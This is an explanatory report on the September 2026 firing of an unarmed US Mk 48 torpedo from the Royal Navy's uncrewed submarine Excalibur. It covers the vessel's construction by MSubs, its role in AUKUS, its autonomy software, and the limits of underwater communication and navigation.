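# The first firing of a US torpedo from a British uncrewed submarine, September 2026

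## What happened, and the terms needed to follow it

On 13 September 2026 the Royal Navy's uncrewed submarine Excalibur fired a US Mk 48 torpedo on a test range off north-west Scotland. The range, near Kyle of Lochalsh, is the British Underwater Test and Evaluation Centre (BUTEC). Excalibur is a 12-metre experimental vessel built by MSubs in Plymouth. The Mk 48 is the US Navy's heavyweight torpedo, which crewed submarines normally fire at ships and other submarines; this one had no explosive warhead. The firing became public on 22 September in *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026), a statement from the Prime Minister's Office that set out Andy Burnham's plans for the UN General Assembly in New York and announced the start of work on a UK–US partnership on AI and autonomy.

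Downing Street described the firing as the first time either Britain or the United States had launched a torpedo from an uncrewed undersea vessel. The claim does not cover other countries, and the blogger Rafidiarimanda (2026) points out in *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway* that Ukraine has already used armed uncrewed craft, some of them underwater, against the Russian fleet in the Black Sea.

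The two governments also described the firing in terms that are both accurate but give rather different impressions. Downing Street called it a "live firing" from an undersea drone. The US Navy called it a proof of concept with an exercise torpedo, in a release quoted in *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland* (Allison, 2026).

### Uncrewed submarines and their relatives

An uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV) is any underwater vehicle that operates without a crew on board, according to *AUKUS Pillar II Signature Project*, a US Department of Defense fact sheet on British, American and Australian plans for such vehicles. The definition covers everything from a drone that two people can lift to a vessel the size of a bus.

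Excalibur is an extra-large uncrewed underwater vehicle (XLUUV), a crewless submarine too big to launch from a torpedo tube. According to Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026), it measures two metres across and displaces 19 tonnes. The US Navy uses the same label for its own, larger Orca. As the Congressional Research Service explained in *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (2024), the US Navy wants such vessels so that its capabilities are spread over more hulls and less concentrated in a few expensive ships.

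Uncrewed submarines can usefully be divided by whether they fit in a torpedo tube, because that determines how they get to sea. A tube on a British or American attack submarine is usually 533 millimetres (21 inches) wide. A drone that fits inside can travel to its working area aboard a crewed submarine, leave through the tube, and in some cases return the same way. The Royal Navy (2025) reported doing this in the Mediterranean under a programme named Project Scylla. Army Recognition's *British Navy begins strategic shift with undersea drone deployment from nuclear submarine* identifies the drone as probably a variant of the Iver4 900, which is 3.8 metres long. A vehicle of that size has room for batteries and sensors but could not carry a Mk 48 torpedo, which is about 5.8 metres long.

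An XLUUV has to start from a port or a support ship and cover the whole distance under its own power. In exchange, its designers get space for a large payload, meaning whatever a vehicle carries for its mission, such as sensors, smaller vehicles or weapons. A photograph with Shephard's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements* shows Excalibur being lowered into the water off Scotland.

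A remotely operated vehicle, or ROV, also has no crew, but it normally trails a cable to a ship or a shore station. The cable carries commands to the vehicle and pictures back, so an operator can control it directly, but the vehicle can go no farther than the cable reaches. ROVs are good for close work such as inspecting a pipeline or a suspected mine. The Royal Navy (2026) reported that its divers demonstrated an ROV called the VideoRay Defender during an allied exercise in the summer of 2026. The divers use it to find mines and other underwater explosives. Navies want XLUUVs for longer journeys, which a cable to a ship would prevent.

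Britain's crewed Astute-class submarines displace 7,400 tonnes, almost 400 times as much as Excalibur, and carry Tomahawk cruise missiles as well as heavyweight torpedoes. Their crews of around a hundred can reload a tube, repair a pump, or recheck a doubtful sonar contact. An XLUUV has nobody aboard, so its builders must automate each task, hand it to people elsewhere over a communications link, or do without it.

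### Heavyweight, lightweight and exercise torpedoes

A torpedo is a weapon that propels itself through water towards a target. Western navies generally use two sizes. The larger, called heavyweight, fits a 533-millimetre tube, and submarines fire it at ships and other submarines. The Mk 48, a heavyweight torpedo, weighs 1.7 tonnes, according to *US and UK achieve historic first with drone submarine torpedo launch* (Szondy, 2026). That is about 9% of the 19-tonne Excalibur's displacement, and the torpedo is nearly half as long as the vessel. Losing that much weight on firing has little effect on a crewed attack submarine, but it is a considerable change for Excalibur.

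Lightweight torpedoes are about 324 millimetres across. Britain's Sting Ray, a typical example, weighs less than 300 kilograms. Helicopters, planes and surface ships launch these weapons, almost always against submarines. Their warheads are much smaller than those of heavyweight torpedoes, with roughly 45 kilograms of explosive in a Sting Ray compared with roughly 300 in a Mk 48. A heavyweight torpedo that explodes beneath a warship's keel can break the ship in two, so an uncrewed vessel carrying a Mk 48 would threaten an opposing fleet's surface ships as well as its submarines.

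A heavyweight torpedo contains an engine and its fuel, a sonar, a computer and a warhead. Many also trail a thin wire or optical fibre, through which the crew of the submarine that fired the torpedo can correct its course until its own sonar finds the target. The latest version of the Royal Navy's heavyweight torpedo, Spearfish, has a fibre-optic link of this kind, according to the navy. A launching vessel therefore needs both a tube and a way to pass data to the torpedo before launch and, if anyone is to guide the weapon, afterwards. Engineers gave Excalibur a specialist management system for firing and controlling the Mk 48, according to Shephard.

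The torpedo that the British uncrewed submarine fired in September 2026 was an American Mk 48, which the Royal Navy does not use. Its submarines carry Spearfish instead. The United States and Australia develop the Mk 48 through a joint programme office with staff from both countries. According to NAVSEA, the US Navy's engineering and procurement command, the agreement behind this arrangement is more than 20 years old. Britain is not part of it.

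An exercise torpedo runs like a war shot but has no explosive warhead. It usually carries recording equipment instead, and a recovery team collects it after the run so that engineers can read the data and reuse the torpedo. Without a warhead, navies can run tests that would otherwise be too dangerous. In 2021 the submarine HMS Talent fired an upgraded Spearfish torpedo at itself three times near the Isle of Skye. The Royal Navy (2021) said the torpedo was programmed to pass the boat safely each time. Such trials provide evidence about launch, propulsion and guidance, but not about the effects of an explosion.

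Downing Street's phrase "live firing" is correct in that a real torpedo left a real vessel, but it does not mean that the torpedo could have sunk anything. Rafidiarimanda's word "inert" is also correct, but it can make the test sound like less than it was, because navies also use the word for training torpedoes for loading practice. The photograph above Barrett's report, *Royal Navy successfully launches US Mk 48 torpedo from uncrewed submersible* (2026), shows sailors of the USS California handling one of these training torpedoes, not the weapon from the Scottish trial.

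### What "autonomous" can mean

"Uncrewed" means only that nobody is on board. There are broadly three possibilities for who or what controls the vehicle.

Remote control means that a person elsewhere commands the vehicle while it is moving. This is harder under water than in the air, because sea water absorbs most radio signals within a short distance. The operator needs a cable, an antenna at or near the surface, or sound signals, which travel far but carry little data.

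A vehicle can instead follow a plan that people load before it leaves. A survey drone might run parallel lines over a stretch of seabed, surface at a fixed hour and send its position. Its autopilot corrects for currents and holds its depth, but the drone doesn't change its task in response to what it passes.

In the most demanding arrangement, software chooses actions from sensor data. The vehicle might turn aside to examine an unexpected sonar contact, or abandon a blocked route. People still set the goal and the limits. In a modest example at Seneca Lake in New York State, the US Navy and its partners tested the REMUS 620, a drone small enough for a torpedo tube. WorkBoat's *Navy, Huntington Ingalls, Woods Hole achieve successful UUV retrieval test* describes how the drone navigated by itself to a full-scale copy of a submarine's tube and docked with a capsule inside.

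One vehicle may use all three methods on a single voyage. It can be steered remotely out of harbour, follow a fixed plan for the transit, and make its own choices once it arrives. Officials and journalists tend to call any of these "autonomous". In 2025 operators in Australia steered Excalibur while it was submerged in British waters, more than 10,000 miles away. This was remote control in the ordinary sense, yet Army Recognition's *UK Excalibur Unmanned Submarine first sea trial strengthens AUKUS Maritime projection* presents it as a breakthrough in autonomous undersea warfare. The Royal Navy (2024) seems to have used the word even more loosely in an account of trials in Australia, where its roughly 30 "autonomous platforms" apparently included sonobuoys, floating devices that listen for submarines and do not steer.

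After the firing, Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, called Excalibur an "autonomous underwater vehicle", but the term does not show how much the vessel had decided for itself. Homing torpedoes have steered by their own sensors since the Second World War. The decision to fire one is separate from this steering, and in a crewed submarine the captain makes it.

### AUKUS and its two pillars

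The trial took place under AUKUS, a security partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in September 2021. Pillar 1 aims to provide Australia with conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines. Defence Industry Europe's *AUKUS defence ministers announce first Pillar II project* describes a May 2026 proposal for Australia to acquire three Virginia-class boats already in US service. Britain and Australia are also developing a new class, SSN-AUKUS. American and British submarines are to begin rotating through HMAS Stirling, a base in Western Australia, with the first US boat due in 2027, according to the British government's *Cutting edge underwater tech for AUKUS forces to be developed* (2026). Although Excalibur is a submarine, its torpedo firing belongs to Pillar 2, which covers other advanced technology. Under Pillar 2, the Australian Department of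 Defence's *AUKUS Advanced Capabilities* lists quantum technology, cyber, electronic warfare, undersea warfare, autonomy and AI, and hypersonic weapons along with defences against them.

Pillar 1's main results are still years away. *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), a brief from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, warns that public trust in the whole partnership will be harder to keep in the meantime if Pillar 2 produces activity without usable equipment. For that reason alone, a torpedo launch that ministers can announce has some political value.

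### Timeline, 2022 to December 2026

- December 2022: the UK Ministry of Defence orders the future Excalibur from MSubs under Project Cetus.
- October 2024: the Royal Navy reports on the trials in Jervis Bay, Australia, in which the three AUKUS partners practised controlling one another's uncrewed systems.
- May 2025: the Royal Navy names the vessel Excalibur.
- July 2025: the Royal Navy reports the launch and recovery of small drones from a crewed submarine under Project Scylla.
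- July and August 2025: operators in Australia control Excalibur in British waters during Exercise Talisman Sabre.
- January 2026: the Royal Navy takes delivery of Excalibur.
- February 2026: a US Navy office for rapid development approves Project Broadsword, the plan to fire a Mk 48 from Excalibur.
- 30 May 2026: the three defence ministers announce the first "signature project" of Pillar 2. It will develop payloads and supporting systems for UUVs, and the Australian Department of Defence (2026) gives 2027 as the start of delivery.
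- 13 September 2026: Excalibur fires the exercise torpedo at BUTEC.
- 22 September 2026: Downing Street announces the firing and the start of work on the AI and autonomy partnership.
- 19 October 2026: Australia's Defence Ministers, in *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (2026), unveil payloads for the country's Ghost Shark and Speartooth UUVs and its BlueBottle surface vessel, as an AUKUS exercise opens in San Diego.
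- 3 November 2026: Naval Today's *Three new sensor payloads to help AUKUS UUVs detect underwater threats* (2026) reports that Britain will lead work on three payloads for all three fleets, with availability planned from 2027. They are a sonar for detailed imaging, a sensor for finding submarines, and a device that acts on a target without striking it or blowing it up.
- 3 December 2026: ASPI publishes its brief on Pillar 2, in which the researcher Bryce Barros proposes judging the work by performance against agreed military needs and by the time it takes to reach the forces, instead of by the number of demonstrations.

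## Building Excalibur in Plymouth, 2022 to May 2025

### The builder

Before it built Excalibur, MSubs had mostly built crewed submarines. According to MSubs' *MANNED SYSTEMS*, the company, also known as Marlin Submarines, has worked in the field since 1986. Its first boats, the diesel-electric S101, S102 and S103, served as pleasure craft, research vessels and military trainers, and in the 1990s it also built submersibles for film productions. More recently it has specialised in small submarines that carry divers and release them underwater.

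One customer for these was the US Special Operations Command. Its divers had traditionally travelled in flooded craft, sitting in cold water for hours, and it wanted a dry alternative. In February 2015, more than 11 years before the torpedo firing, MSubs launched a prototype in Plymouth, the S351, for the command to evaluate (Ocean News & Technology, *M Subs Ltd launches Prototype Submersible*, 2015).

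MSubs has close links with Submergence Group, a Texas-based firm. Ocean News & Technology called MSubs its subsidiary, while Plymouth City Council's *Global innovator in marine autonomy expands into Freeport* calls the two sister companies. UDT's conference biography *Brett Phaneuf* names Phaneuf as founder and chief executive of both. The council put the Plymouth workforce at 80 in 2023, which is very small for a submarine builder. MSubs has kept growing since, and Ocean News & Technology's *Womble Bond Dickinson Advises M Subs Limited on Strategic Plymouth Acquisition* (2026) records its purchase of more premises in the city.

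### Manta, the converted test vehicle

The Royal Navy's first large uncrewed submarine was a converted crewed submersible, the S201, which MSubs had built in about 2005 so that engineers could develop underwater autonomy software with a person on board. In September 2019 the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), a government body that funds outside research for the armed forces, gave the company £1 million and twelve months to refit it for uncrewed use. Scott's *UK reveals XLUUV award for MSubs* dates the public announcement to March 2020. A further £1.5 million was available if the first tests went well, according to the government's *£2.5-million investment in XL autonomous submarine development*.

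The converted vessel, nicknamed Manta, was 9 metres long and weighed just under 9 tonnes. It could run for 48 hours and reach 12 knots. It first dived autonomously a little over a year after the conversion began, according to *Dstl and DASA research underpins Royal Navy maritime autonomy*, an account of work by DASA and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research arm.

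Unmanned Systems Technology described one early trial off Plymouth in which Manta carried a forward-looking Sonardyne sonar. Bad weather cut the planned week to one day, but the team resumed a few weeks later. The vessel spent much of the time at or near the surface, where its operators could receive live data. It also made submerged runs through the Hand Deeps reef in the English Channel to test how well the sonar detected rocks. MSubs' chief engineer, Matt Troughton, said the next test would be to aim the vessel at known rocks and make sure it could avoid them.

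In September 2022, Manta took part in REPMUS, an annual exercise for uncrewed vessels off Portugal. It towed a string of underwater microphones called Krait and hunted submarines that allied navies had provided as targets. According to Dstl, the project gave the ministry the confidence to order a larger vessel. The navy called that vessel its first crewless submarine, but *The uncrewed submarine CETUS for the Royal Navy is launched* (Molinelli, 2025) more precisely describes it as the second demonstrator and the first purpose-built one.

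### The Cetus contract

The Submarine Delivery Agency, which procures and supports submarines for the ministry, began looking for a builder in early 2022. The tender notice, reproduced in Defence Online's *AUV DEMONSTRATOR DESIGN, BUILD AND TECHNICAL SUPPORT CONTRACT*, valued the contract at £21.5 million over five years from July. According to Shephard Media's *UK hunts for extra large autonomous underwater vehicle*, the agency wanted a vessel 8 to 12 metres long that would lower the risk of buying operational ones later.

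MSubs won the contract with a price about £6 million below the estimate. Contracts Finder (2022), the government's procurement register, records a £15.4 million contract for design, construction and technical support, awarded on 11 November 2022 and running to November 2027. The Royal Navy (2022) announced the order on 1 December as Project Cetus, named after a sea monster in Greek myth.

*UKDI*, a case study that the government published in October 2025, wrongly states that MSubs delivered the vessel in November 2022. The contract dates from that month, and the same case study says that sea trials started in February 2025. It may be based on the original press material, since it attributes to Lieutenant Commander David Iwanek a remark almost identical to one that the navy had attributed to another officer, Andrew Witts, in December 2022.

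The schedule slipped a little. Shephard Media's *UK Royal Navy buys autonomous uncrewed submarine* cites an earlier plan for delivery in the financial year 2023–24, but by the time of the order the target was the end of 2024. A crane lowered the vessel into the water at Turnchapel Wharf in Plymouth on 28 February 2025, according to Naval News' *UK’s CETUS XLUUV launched by MSubs in Plymouth*, which drew on photographs posted on X.

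The naming followed on 15 May at the Devonport naval base, before 200 guests, including representatives of the AUKUS countries. Honorary Captain Peaches Golding broke a bottle of Plymouth gin over the vessel, according to Naval Technology (2025). Its new name, Excalibur, refers both to King Arthur's sword and to an experimental high-speed submarine that the navy tested in the 1950s and 1960s. According to the Royal Navy (2025), Rear Admiral James Parkin said that the navy took ownership that day. The formal handover did not take place until the following winter.

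The £15.4 million came from the Anti-Submarine Warfare Spearhead programme, which the *UKDI* case study values at £400 million over seven years. Cetus's share was less than 4% of that and did not cover the main trials. The Submarine Delivery Agency's *CETUS Trials and Evaluation* (2025), a notice from April 2025, describes a plan to pay MSubs another £10.5 million before tax for up to three years of testing. The navy had originally meant to operate the vessel itself, but the notice changed the plan to commercial operation. The agency argued that only the designer knew the vessel well enough to run it safely, and that using another operator would cause delay, add cost and risk damage. In June 2026 the agency awarded MSubs a £6.7 million trials contract lasting until May 2028, the UK Defence Journal (2026) reported, bringing the total with the building contract to about £22 million.

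### Inside the vessel

At a conference in Oslo in March 2025, MSubs' naval architect, Callum McCullough, called the vessel "a pick-up truck of the sea". Excalibur has an open load space between two pressure vessels, one towards the bow and the other towards the stern.

A pressure vessel is a sealed container that keeps the air inside at surface pressure. At a depth of 300 metres, the water pushes on it with about 30 times atmospheric pressure, so its walls must be thick and heavy. Designers therefore use it only for what needs to stay dry, mainly electronics. The rest of a submarine can flood, and its outer skin can be light because the water presses equally on both sides.

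MSubs' earlier uncrewed designs borrowed their hulls from the company's crewed boats, according to *Unmanned Submersibles*, a National Oceanography Centre directory entry. They kept most equipment inside the pressure hull, where people could service it without lifting the vehicle out of the water. Excalibur's engineers expected to lift it out, and they divided it into ten sections. McCullough said faults were inevitable and that technicians could reach everything quickly when one occurred.

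**Power and steering.** The battery packs sit outside the pressure hull, and an electric motor turns a propeller at the stern. MSubs designed the battery system and the main motor in its own workshops. Army Recognition describes the batteries as lithium-ion, which is plausible, but the government's announcements call the vessel only "battery powered". Four large fins steer the vessel. Baird Maritime's *XLUUV ordered for UK Royal Navy* describes a design with the fins in an X instead of the usual upright cross, so that every fin helps both to turn the vessel and to change its depth.

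**Ballast and trim.** The published descriptions do not explain how Excalibur adjusts its buoyancy. Like any submarine, it must weigh as much as the water it displaces to hover or cruise level, with that weight balanced between bow and stern. A payload in a flooded space matters mainly for the difference between its weight and the weight of the water it displaces. The 1.7-tonne Mk 48, for example, displaces roughly 1.3 tonnes of sea water. When the torpedo leaves and water fills the gap, Excalibur becomes lighter by about 0.4 tonnes, or about 2% of its displacement, and must compensate by taking in water or pushing itself down with its fins.

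Satellite signals do not reach a submerged vessel, so it has to work out its position from its own movements. Manta used Sonardyne's SPRINT-Nav, which combines motion sensors with a device that measures speed by bouncing sound off the seabed. Small errors add up over time, and the vessel must correct them by surfacing or by comparing its surroundings with a map. MSubs and Sonardyne tried a version of the map method in 2021, when Manta navigated off Plymouth using seabed depths gathered by its own sonar. Defense Advancement's *Advanced Autonomous Naval Platform Capabilities for UK Defense Sector* reported that the two companies saw Project Cetus as a further opportunity at the time. The official announcements about Excalibur do not list the equipment it finally received.

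The central payload bay rests on a carbon-fibre chassis and can carry five tonnes, according to Naval Technology, which gives its volume as nine cubic metres. Molinelli describes a two-metre cube, or eight cubic metres, plus small spaces near the bow and stern that probably account for the difference. Builders can insert another section to double the capacity. They can also use space for more batteries to extend the range, but Scott notes in *UK awards contract for Cetus extra-large AUV* that this reduces the payload.

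A Mk 48 is well within the weight limit, but at about 5.8 metres it is too long even for a doubled bay, so the team that armed Excalibur in 2026 could not load it like other cargo.

### The autonomy software

The software that steers the vessel came from Marine AI, another Plymouth company and part of the same group as the builder, MSubs. The UDT biography says that Marine AI grew out of MSubs, and Exeter Science Park's *Marine AI* names MSubs as its parent company.

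That program had two forerunners, Manta and the Mayflower Autonomous Ship, which shared a control system. The Mayflower, an uncrewed surface vessel that MSubs built with partners, crossed the Atlantic in 2022. Marine AI traces its products back to the Mayflower and sells them under the name GuardianAI. Ocean Autonomy Cluster, a Norwegian industry group that Marine AI joined, lists Excalibur among the vessels using Marine AI's technology.

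Baird Maritime's *XV Excalibur* says the software plans routes, builds a picture of the vessel's surroundings, and operates the vessel's moving parts and electrical systems. It can steer around obstacles in three dimensions, whereas a ship's autopilot can only turn left or right. The industry group's account adds that the software merges data from several sensors and records its decisions so that people can replay and check each one afterwards. Neither description mentions choosing a target or releasing a weapon.

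These claims come from suppliers and include no results from Excalibur. Baird Maritime writes that continuous communication with support vessels will keep the software fully informed. Under water, that would need a cable or a sound link to a nearby ship, which suits a trial but would give away the position of a vessel on a secret patrol. The Submarine Delivery Agency's April 2025 notice gave reducing the risks of underwater autonomy as a reason for the trials, which implies that the agency did not yet consider those risks resolved.

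### Size, range and depth

The Ministry of Defence published the main design figures in *£15.4 million contract for first cutting-edge Navy crewless submarine*. Later official statements revised some of them, and the trade press added others.

| Characteristic | Published figure | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 m | Official |
| Diameter | 2.2 m in 2022; 2 m in 2025 | Official; the later figure is probably rounded |
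| Weight | 17 tonnes in 2022; 19 tonnes in 2025; 25 tonnes with full payload | Official |
| Range | Up to 1,000 miles | Official design figure |
| Range | 1,000 nautical miles | Baird Maritime only |
| Range | Over 3,000 nautical miles | Army Recognition; no official support for Excalibur |
| Endurance | About five days | Naval News and Baird Maritime; not in official announcements |
| Endurance | Over 30 days | Army Recognition; no official support |
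| Maximum depth | Greater than that of the navy's crewed submarines | Official, but without a number |

The ministry wanted a vessel that would fit inside a shipping container, so that it could travel by ship or lorry to wherever the fleet needed it, and this partly determined its dimensions. A standard 40-foot container is just over 12 metres long and about 2.35 metres wide inside, which leaves the vessel almost no room to spare.

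The different weights given for Excalibur can be reconciled. Seventeen tonnes was a forecast from before construction. The navy gave 19 tonnes for the finished vessel, and the *UKDI* case study rounds this up to 20. Adding the payload bay's five-tonne capacity gives 25.

Excalibur would have to average about 7 knots to cover its stated range of 1,000 miles within its five-day endurance. Its batteries would last much longer at low speed, because the power needed rises roughly with the cube of speed, but at 4 knots the same journey would take nine days. Either the vessel cruises fairly fast for its type or the 1,000-mile figure is based on carrying extra batteries, an option the ministry mentioned in its announcement.

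The claimed range of 3,000 nautical miles probably belongs to a different vessel. In 2020 the government associated that range, and missions of up to three months, with the DASA programme that produced Manta. Manta could not have come close to that range, since 48 hours at its top speed would take it only 576 nautical miles. Molinelli explains that the navy had spoken of wanting a much larger vessel, about 30 metres long, with such a range and months of endurance. Army Recognition seems to have attributed these hoped-for capabilities to Excalibur.

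The difference matters for any role in the North Atlantic. The Faroe Islands lie in the passage between Scotland and Iceland that Russian submarines use to reach the open ocean, roughly 800 miles from Plymouth in a straight line. With a range of 1,000 miles, Excalibur could not get there and back without a support ship or a nearer port. The true figures may be somewhat better than those of 2022, since the government's *Atlantic Bastion plans advancing* reports that the vessel exceeded several of its original specifications in acceptance trials, though it does not name them.

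### What the navy wanted to learn

In May 2025 the navy described Excalibur as a demonstrator that would carry out no operational duties, and assigned it to the Fleet Experimentation Squadron alongside XV Patrick Blackett, a surface ship used for the same purpose. Commodore Marcus Rose, who worked on the navy's future underwater equipment, said the trials would teach the navy how to operate uncrewed vessels of this size.

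The *UKDI* case study lists technical questions about autonomous decision-making, smaller sensors, methods of launch and recovery, and the security of the vessel's systems. Naval News names three main uses under consideration: hunting submarines, working on or near the seabed, and gathering intelligence. The navy also wanted its own people to gain confidence in a machine that would spend days out of sight with no captain to report what went wrong. Its owners would have only its recordings, and they would need to get the vessel back to read them.

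Both the navy and the ministry called the vessel "unarmed" in 2022 and said it would listen for hostile ships and submarines and watch over seabed cables and pipelines. Baird Maritime came closest to describing a planned weapon when it reported in its coverage of the order that the payload bay would carry mines as well as sensors and smaller vehicles. The official announcements from 2022 do not mention mines.

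The navy's longer-term interest in weapons was nevertheless public before Cetus began. When Admiral Tony Radakin, then its head, announced the Manta contract in March 2020, he spoke of uncrewed systems increasing "our reach and lethality". That month Covert Shores' *Pioneering Extra-Large UUV* (2020), an analysis of the project, said the navy ultimately envisaged armed combat roles for very large uncrewed submarines, but would first have to work through the legal implications of automated decisions in armed robots.

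The April 2025 trials notice asked MSubs to demonstrate "military utility through payload tests" without restricting the kind of payload. The agency also intended to seek payloads from other suppliers through open competition. So although "unarmed" accurately described the vessel the navy ordered, the contract did not rule out arming it later.

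## Trials without weapons, summer 2025 to early 2026

### Excalibur under control from Australia

Two months after Excalibur's naming ceremony, operators in Australia took control of the vessel while it was submerged in British waters. The trial was part of Maritime Big Play, a series of AUKUS experiments, and took place during Talisman Sabre, a large exercise that Australia and the United States lead every two years. The Royal Navy (2025) described this as being able to communicate with the submerged vessel from the other side of the world. The operating centre was more than 10,000 miles from Excalibur's home in Plymouth.

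According to the Australian Department of Defence (2025), the team at Jervis Bay in New South Wales showed that it could transfer "mission control" of the vessel back to the UK. Mission control normally means the authority to give a vehicle its tasks, such as where to go and when to stop, while its own software works the fins and the motor. The two governments have not published which commands the operators sent, how long they held control, or how the signals travelled from the surface down to the vessel. An antenna trailing near the surface would have allowed ordinary radio contact, whereas sending sound signals from a support ship would have been a harder test.

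It is also unclear which country the operators came from. Barton, in *UK's Submarine Delivery Agency hands Excalibur XLUUV over to Royal Navy*, says they were Royal Navy personnel. The Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year’s successes as they look ahead* (2026) mentions only "personnel based in Australia", but presents the trial as proof that the allies can take command of each other's equipment. If the operators were British, the trial was mainly a test of a long-distance link.

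In August 2025 the navy said the trial had demonstrated "interchangeability", which means that one ally's weapon or part works in another ally's platform. In December the government's *Atlantic Bastion plans advancing* used a more modest and more accurate term, "interoperability", which means that allied forces can operate together, each with its own equipment. The December notice dates the trial to August, but the Australian department had already reported it on 23 July.

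Operators had controlled uncrewed systems over such a distance before. In October 2024, according to the Australian Department of Defence, operators in the United States controlled systems near Jervis Bay, and operators at Jervis Bay controlled others off the American coast. The Royal Navy used a system called Strike Net that autumn to control its allies' remotely piloted craft. The Excalibur trial differed because water separated the vessel from the nearest antenna.

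### Why control is hard under water

Salt makes sea water a good conductor of electricity. A radio wave that enters it sets up electric currents, which turn the wave's energy into heat. *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026), a survey of underwater networks, gives a typical conductivity of 4 siemens per metre. At that conductivity, the wave's amplitude falls to 37% of its starting level after roughly 250/√f metres, where f is the frequency in hertz. A 1 MHz signal, in the AM radio range, falls to that level after 25 centimetres and loses 98% of its amplitude after one metre.

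Lower frequencies reach deeper. At 10 kHz the same formula gives 2.5 metres, and navies use such frequencies to broadcast to submarines a short way below the surface. The transmitting antennas are enormous and built on land, so a submarine can receive these messages but cannot reply the same way. Light can carry far more data, but absorption and scattering soon weaken it. The survey reports more than a gigabit per second over 100 metres in the best conditions.

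The remaining option is sound. *Hierarchical Edge Computing in SAGSIN* (2026), a paper on marine sensor networks, gives acoustic links a range of tens of kilometres and a usual capacity of 1 to 10 kilobits per second. *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) gives only tens to hundreds of bits per second for the low frequencies that travel farthest. A 100-kilobyte sonar image would take almost three minutes to send at 5 kilobits per second and more than two hours at 100 bits per second. Even at the lower rate, a very short position report would take only a second or so.

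Sound is also slow, travelling through water at about 1,500 metres per second. If Excalibur were 15 kilometres from a support ship, a message would take 10 seconds to arrive and a reply another 10.

The journey from the ship to Australia would add only about half a second. A radio signal takes about a quarter of a second to go up to a satellite in geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres above the equator, and back down, and two such hops would cover the distance between Britain and Australia. Sound would take some 20 times as long to cross the 15 kilometres of water. *Underwater Acoustic Channel Library* (2026) puts the difference in speed between sound in water and radio waves at five orders of magnitude.

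Suppose Excalibur is travelling at 7 knots, or 3.6 metres per second, when its sonar detects an obstacle. The warning reaches the ship after 10 seconds. Even if an operator reacts instantly, the order to turn arrives 10 seconds later, by which time the vessel has moved 72 metres, six times its own length. Echoes from the surface and the seabed can also garble a message, and each repeat takes at least another 10 seconds. *Semantic Communication for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) notes that this delay complicates closed-loop control, in which each command depends on the result of the last.

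An operator who wants a faster link can bring the vessel up, but radar, aircraft and passing ships may detect an antenna or hull at the surface. In February 2026 John Aitken, a retired submarine officer who now works for the defence company Thales, told the House of Commons Defence Committee that a vehicle with little power might get caught near the surface and be unable to drive itself back down (*One-off Session on Undersea Activity*, 2026).

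The Maritime Executive's *UK Tests Out Drone Boats for Maintaining Comms with Submersibles* describes a British plan to receive signals from Excalibur while it stays submerged. An uncrewed boat would release a group of C-Stars, smaller sailing drones about a metre long, to listen at the surface. The government is paying for a ten-month programme that includes sea trials. According to Rozouvan, in *ZeroUSV, Oshen, and MarineAI to develop communications for underwater platforms*, the drones would cover about 26 square kilometres. Excalibur could cross a circle of that area at 7 knots in less than half an hour, so the drones would have to move with the submarine or wait where it was due to pass.

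The C-Stars would let people ashore know where the vessel was and whether it was working properly, which would be valuable during a long dive. But as described, they only receive signals, so orders would still have to reach the vessel another way. Excalibur's own signals could also still reveal its position.

### What the vessel must do alone

With delays this long, Excalibur has to hold its depth, avoid obstacles and track its position without help. It also needs instructions for what to do if a sensor fails or the link drops. People can still set the route, occasionally change the task, and recall the vessel. They cannot steer it through a difficult passage, as the pilot of an aerial drone could, unless it stays close to a ship or keeps an antenna near the surface.

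Brett Phaneuf, the head of MSubs, told the same committee hearing that increasingly sophisticated onboard software was helping to solve the communications problem. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the fixed speed of sound supports his claim. Better modems may carry more data but will not reduce that delay, whereas software can replace the constant stream of small corrections. Phaneuf did not think software could replace human judgement about a threat, and said trained teams would still have to work out what the data meant.

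This division of work is manageable on an unarmed survey, because the vessel can record a puzzling sonar contact, carry on, and leave the data for analysts to examine later. Delay is more serious with a weapon, because anyone ordering a shot over a 15-kilometre acoustic link would be relying on information at least 10 seconds old, and the order would take at least another 10 seconds to arrive.

### The quantum clock

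In October 2025 the Royal Navy (2025) announced that Excalibur had gone to sea with a quantum optical atomic clock, the first aboard any underwater vessel. The clock, Tiqker, came from Infleqtion, an American quantum technology company with a British branch. An atomic clock keeps time by locking a signal to a frequency that atoms absorb. Tiqker uses light instead of the microwaves used in older models. Light oscillates tens of thousands of times faster, so the clock can divide time much more finely.

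The navy presented the trial as a step towards better navigation without satellites. A submerged vessel relies instead on accelerometers, which measure changes in speed, and gyroscopes, which measure turns. A computer adds up the accelerations to get the speed, then adds up the speeds to get the distance travelled, so any error in the measured acceleration accumulates twice. Over short periods, a constant acceleration error *a* produces a position error of ½*at*² after time *t*. If *a* is 0.0001 metres per second squared, about a hundred-thousandth of gravity, the estimated position is wrong by 18 centimetres after one minute and 18 metres after ten.

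*AI-Aided Advancements in Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Navigation* (2026), a review, considers such inertial systems unsuitable for long missions on their own. Engineers usually add a Doppler velocity log, which Manta carried to measure its speed from seabed echoes. Because the log measures speed directly, errors accumulate only once, when speed is converted to position, but its sound beams have to reach the seabed.

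Even with this help, the estimated position drifts. *Learning-Based System Identification for DVL-Constrained AUV Localization* (2026) reports an average drift of about 100 metres per hour for a small test vehicle, calculated from runs of around 15 minutes. Excalibur probably carries better instruments, but at that rate its estimated position would be off by about 12 kilometres after a five-day voyage.

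The navigation computer needs a clock to time each acceleration, but the clock does not measure the movement itself. At 7 knots Excalibur moves less than 4 millimetres in a thousandth of a second, so an ordinary quartz clock is easily accurate enough. The navy and Infleqtion both wrote that Tiqker could provide a "time heartbeat" that smooths out the noise behind navigation drift. They seem to overstate what a better clock can do by itself, because most of the drift comes from the motion sensors.

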